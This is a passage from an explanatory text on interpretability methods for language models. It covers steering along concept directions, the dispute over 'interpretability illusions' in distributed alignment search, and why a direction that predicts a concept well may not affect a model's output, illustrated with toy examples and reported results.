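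The researchers then gave each model a note and had it pick the note's chapter from 17 lettered options, while they added the right chapter's direction at the last token. They chose the layer and strength using half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the right letter rose by 0.069 from a baseline of 0.376. The researchers also ran four controls to test other explanations for such gains.

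| Control | What changes | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | shuffle the chapter labels before finding the direction | the procedure finds a helpful direction whatever the labels |
| Wrong chapter | add the direction for another chapter | any push towards medical content helps |
| Random direction | add a random vector of the same length | any disturbance of this size helps |
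| Unembedding | add the vector that directly raises the right letter's logit | the direction is only a shortcut to the answer |

The direction in Qwen3-8B-Base was almost perpendicular to the vector for the correct letter (cosine 0.003), and adding the letter's vector did not reproduce the effect. In a separate test, three models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes. The right chapter's direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 notes, while the wrong chapter's direction made the results worse.

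Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate a chapter-specific effect by subtracting the average effect of random directions from the effect of the chapter's direction. This effect is 0.044 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.033 in the pretrained Gemma-3-27B. In the Gemma model, however, the chapter's direction raised the right letter's probability by only 0.0015, an effect that might be zero. Almost all of the 0.033 comes from random directions lowering that probability. In two of the other Gemma models, the chapter-specific effect was zero or slightly negative.

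The prompt in the paper's appendix also pairs several chapter names with the wrong diagnosis codes. For example, it lists circulatory diseases as 460–519, which is the range for respiratory diseases. These errors make the absolute probabilities hard to interpret, though the prompt was the same for all the directions.

A weak result can mean that the push was too small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a push that had worked in Qwen, only 13 of the 1,624 written diagnoses changed, and a random direction changed 12. Gemma's activations are much larger, so the push was 2% as large as the typical difference between chapters. Raising it to 55% changed 118 answers. They therefore recommend reporting how many outputs changed at all.

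They also found that negative pushes lowered the probability of the right letter, and take this as evidence that the models use these representations. But in the linear case, the effects of positive and negative pushes both depend only on w · d. The pushes show that the output responds to movement along the direction, and the labelled notes show that activations vary along it. Both can be true of a direction that doesn't carry the concept to the output, because one part of the direction can account for the variation and another for the effect on the output.

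### A swap that works through the wrong part

Let h = (a, b), where a is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and b is always 0. The output equals b, so it never depends on the concept. Let d be the direction (1, 1)/√2.

| Operation | Activation before | Activation after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap along d, from (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 becomes 1 |
| Remove d | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 becomes −0.5 |
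| Swap a only | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | stays 0 |
| Swap b only | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | stays 0 |
| Swap the whole activation | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | stays 0 |

Swapping along d changes the output even though swapping either half of d alone has no effect. The activations h and h′ differ along a, so (h′ − h) · d is nonzero, and swapping along d also changes the activation along b. This changes the output because b makes w · d nonzero.

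Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They call the two halves of such a direction disconnected (a, which has no effect on the output) and dormant (b, which would affect it but doesn't vary). They also give an equivalent description using s = (a + b)/√2 and t = (a − b)/√2. The output is (s − t)/√2, and in every natural run s and t are equal, so they cancel. Changing only s breaks the cancellation, just as ablating one of the two constant nodes did in the example from Niels and Iván.

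#### The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small

MLP layers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, the last step of each MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that the model uses to represent which name comes first in the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that swaps along it produce the intended answer. They applied DAS to the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and to the residual stream just after it.

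The table shows how much of the logit difference each swap removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the whole activation has no useful effect. In the residual stream, the direction keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal. The split is only approximate there, because every part of the residual stream can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore defined the disconnected part as the part that does not affect where the three Name Mover Heads attend.

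The researchers could even find a more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the success of a trained swap there is weak evidence of what the MLP had learned. Removal had the same weakness. In GPT2-XL, they imitated edits to stored facts with an operation like removal, using a vector that need not have length 1. The operation's effect disappeared when they left out the disconnected part.

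### The dispute over "illusion"

Several of the researchers who developed DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. The network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third coordinate clearly carries the signal. Yet swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes h to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, the same output as swapping the third coordinate.

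Wu and colleagues apply the split to the third coordinate's own direction, (0, 0, 1), whose connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect. They argue that a plainly genuine direction therefore counts as an illusion under this test.

The 20% depends on the length of the vector. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. Rescaling therefore makes the direction look better, not worse as Wu and colleagues state. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the genuine one. Neither version of the test can tell the two directions apart in this network, so the broader criticism still holds. The test fails here because the third coordinate carries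 the signal, and the connected part of either direction captures it. The test is more informative in the layer 8 MLP, where swapping the whole activation shows that there is almost no signal to capture.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The swap reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The logit difference also falls by about 50% when the right answer's probability drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this effect would together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction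 need not work for any other fact.

They also reject the word "illusion". They see variation in disconnected dimensions as an ordinary fact about a network's geometry, and they say the toy network can be described as computing x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. But they point out that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

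Much of the disagreement is about which claim the swap should support. The swap proves that someone can control the output by changing this coordinate. But Makelov and colleagues are right that it isn't enough to show that the model uses the direction to pass on the order of the names, because it relies on a state like (0, 1) that the network never enters.

#### Later diagnostics

One check, suggested by Grant and colleagues, is to project the patched activation onto the convex hull of the natural activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In the two-coordinate example, this moves (0, 1) to (0, 0), and the effect disappears. The check can also reject genuine effects, because an average of natural activations may be unnatural. In Grant and colleagues' example of a small classifier, the midpoint of the two class-A inputs has a score of 0, which means class B.

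They also warn that a patch may look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extension of the same example, the patched network gives class A when a context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, the value must exceed 1 to produce class C.

The experiments with planted pathways show that an optimiser will use a shortcut if one exists. On the task about "he" and "she", Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that push individual neurons outside their usual ranges, and 81–100% of its successful swaps relied mostly on those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they also kept the search away from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining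 successes still relied on the planted pathways.

### Why the best predictor may have no effect

Researchers often choose a direction because it predicts a concept. Joshi and colleagues stress that how well a concept can be read from an activation is different from how changing the activation affects the output. The two measures can even rank directions in opposite orders.

Suppose a concept c is 1 or −1 and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let h = (c + n, n) and let the output be h₁ + h₂ = c + 2n, which depends on the concept. The table compares three directions.

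| Direction | Accuracy in predicting c | Change in output from adding α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1)/√2 | 100% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 84% | 1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 69% | 1.41 |

The first direction predicts perfectly because subtracting h₂ from h₁ cancels the noise. But moving along it raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. We would get the second direction by subtracting the average activation for c = −1 from the average for c = 1. It predicts less well, but moving along it changes the output. Training a predictor favors directions that separate the concept from noise, regardless of how later layers respond to them.

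The medical study shows the same mismatch between layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapters are about equally easy to distinguish at most layers, including some where the difference in effect between the weakest and strongest pushes was 0.283 and others where it was 0.022. At layer 25, a direction built from raw averages raised the correct letter's probability by at most 0.003, while the direction built from sparse-autoencoder features raised it by up to 0.038.

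II-Medical-8B, a model with additional medical training, is a more extreme case. It gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes, even though its activations just before the answer separated the right chapter from the others more clearly than those of any other model in the study. The information was present but had almost no influence on the answer. Adding the right chapter's direction raised the probability of the right letter from 0.062 to 0.135, so the output could respond to that direction.

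Feature similarity between two runs does not reliably predict the effect of removing the features they share. In the experiments on written reasoning, when the direct and reasoned runs had above-median feature similarity, removing the shared features was only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median effect.

### Several directions for one concept

A direction that passes every test may be one of many that do. If the output is h₂, adding the same amount along (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, 0.8) has the same effect, although the directions are about 74° apart. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, far more directions have the same value of w · d. In a real model, Makelov and colleagues validated two directions in the residual stream, one from DAS and one from the gradient of the Name Movers' attention. Their cosine is 0.78, so they are about 39° apart, and swapping along either one removed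 more than 100% of the logit difference.

Liu and Chen searched for further directions in unmodified Pythia-6.9B. They trained a new direction perpendicular to the one that ordinary DAS had found and to the top principal components of the activations. The table shows how often swaps along the new direction produced the intended answer.

| Principal components excluded | "he" or "she" | Subject–verb agreement | Indirect object |
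|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 18.7% | 8.8% |
| 32 | 1.1% | 8.5% | 2.4% |

None of the 2,232 successes in the first row relied on neurons outside their usual ranges, though the check can miss unnatural combinations. Liu and Chen take this as a sign that the genuine signal spans more than a few directions. Most of what DAS can use for "he" and "she" seems to lie within the top 32 components, while some of the signal for subject–verb agreement extends beyond them.

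If several directions carry a concept and any one of them is enough, removing one changes nothing, as with backup heads. Only the subspace that contains them all is necessary, so removing the concept requires removing that whole subspace.

The texts used to find a direction also affect what we can call it. Suppose the topic changes in every pair of texts that differ in sentiment. A direction found from those pairs might carry sentiment, topic or a mixture, and testing it on more pairs of the same kind can't settle which. Joshi and colleagues describe the possibilities that an experiment can't tell apart as an equivalence class. Texts on one topic with different sentiments would help narrow them down, because a direction for topic alone wouldn't separate those texts.

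If pushing a model's activations along a direction changes its answer, that supports the claim that the direction can affect the answer. Calling it "the sentiment direction" also implies that no perpendicular direction would work. Researchers can test this by searching for one, as Liu and Chen did.
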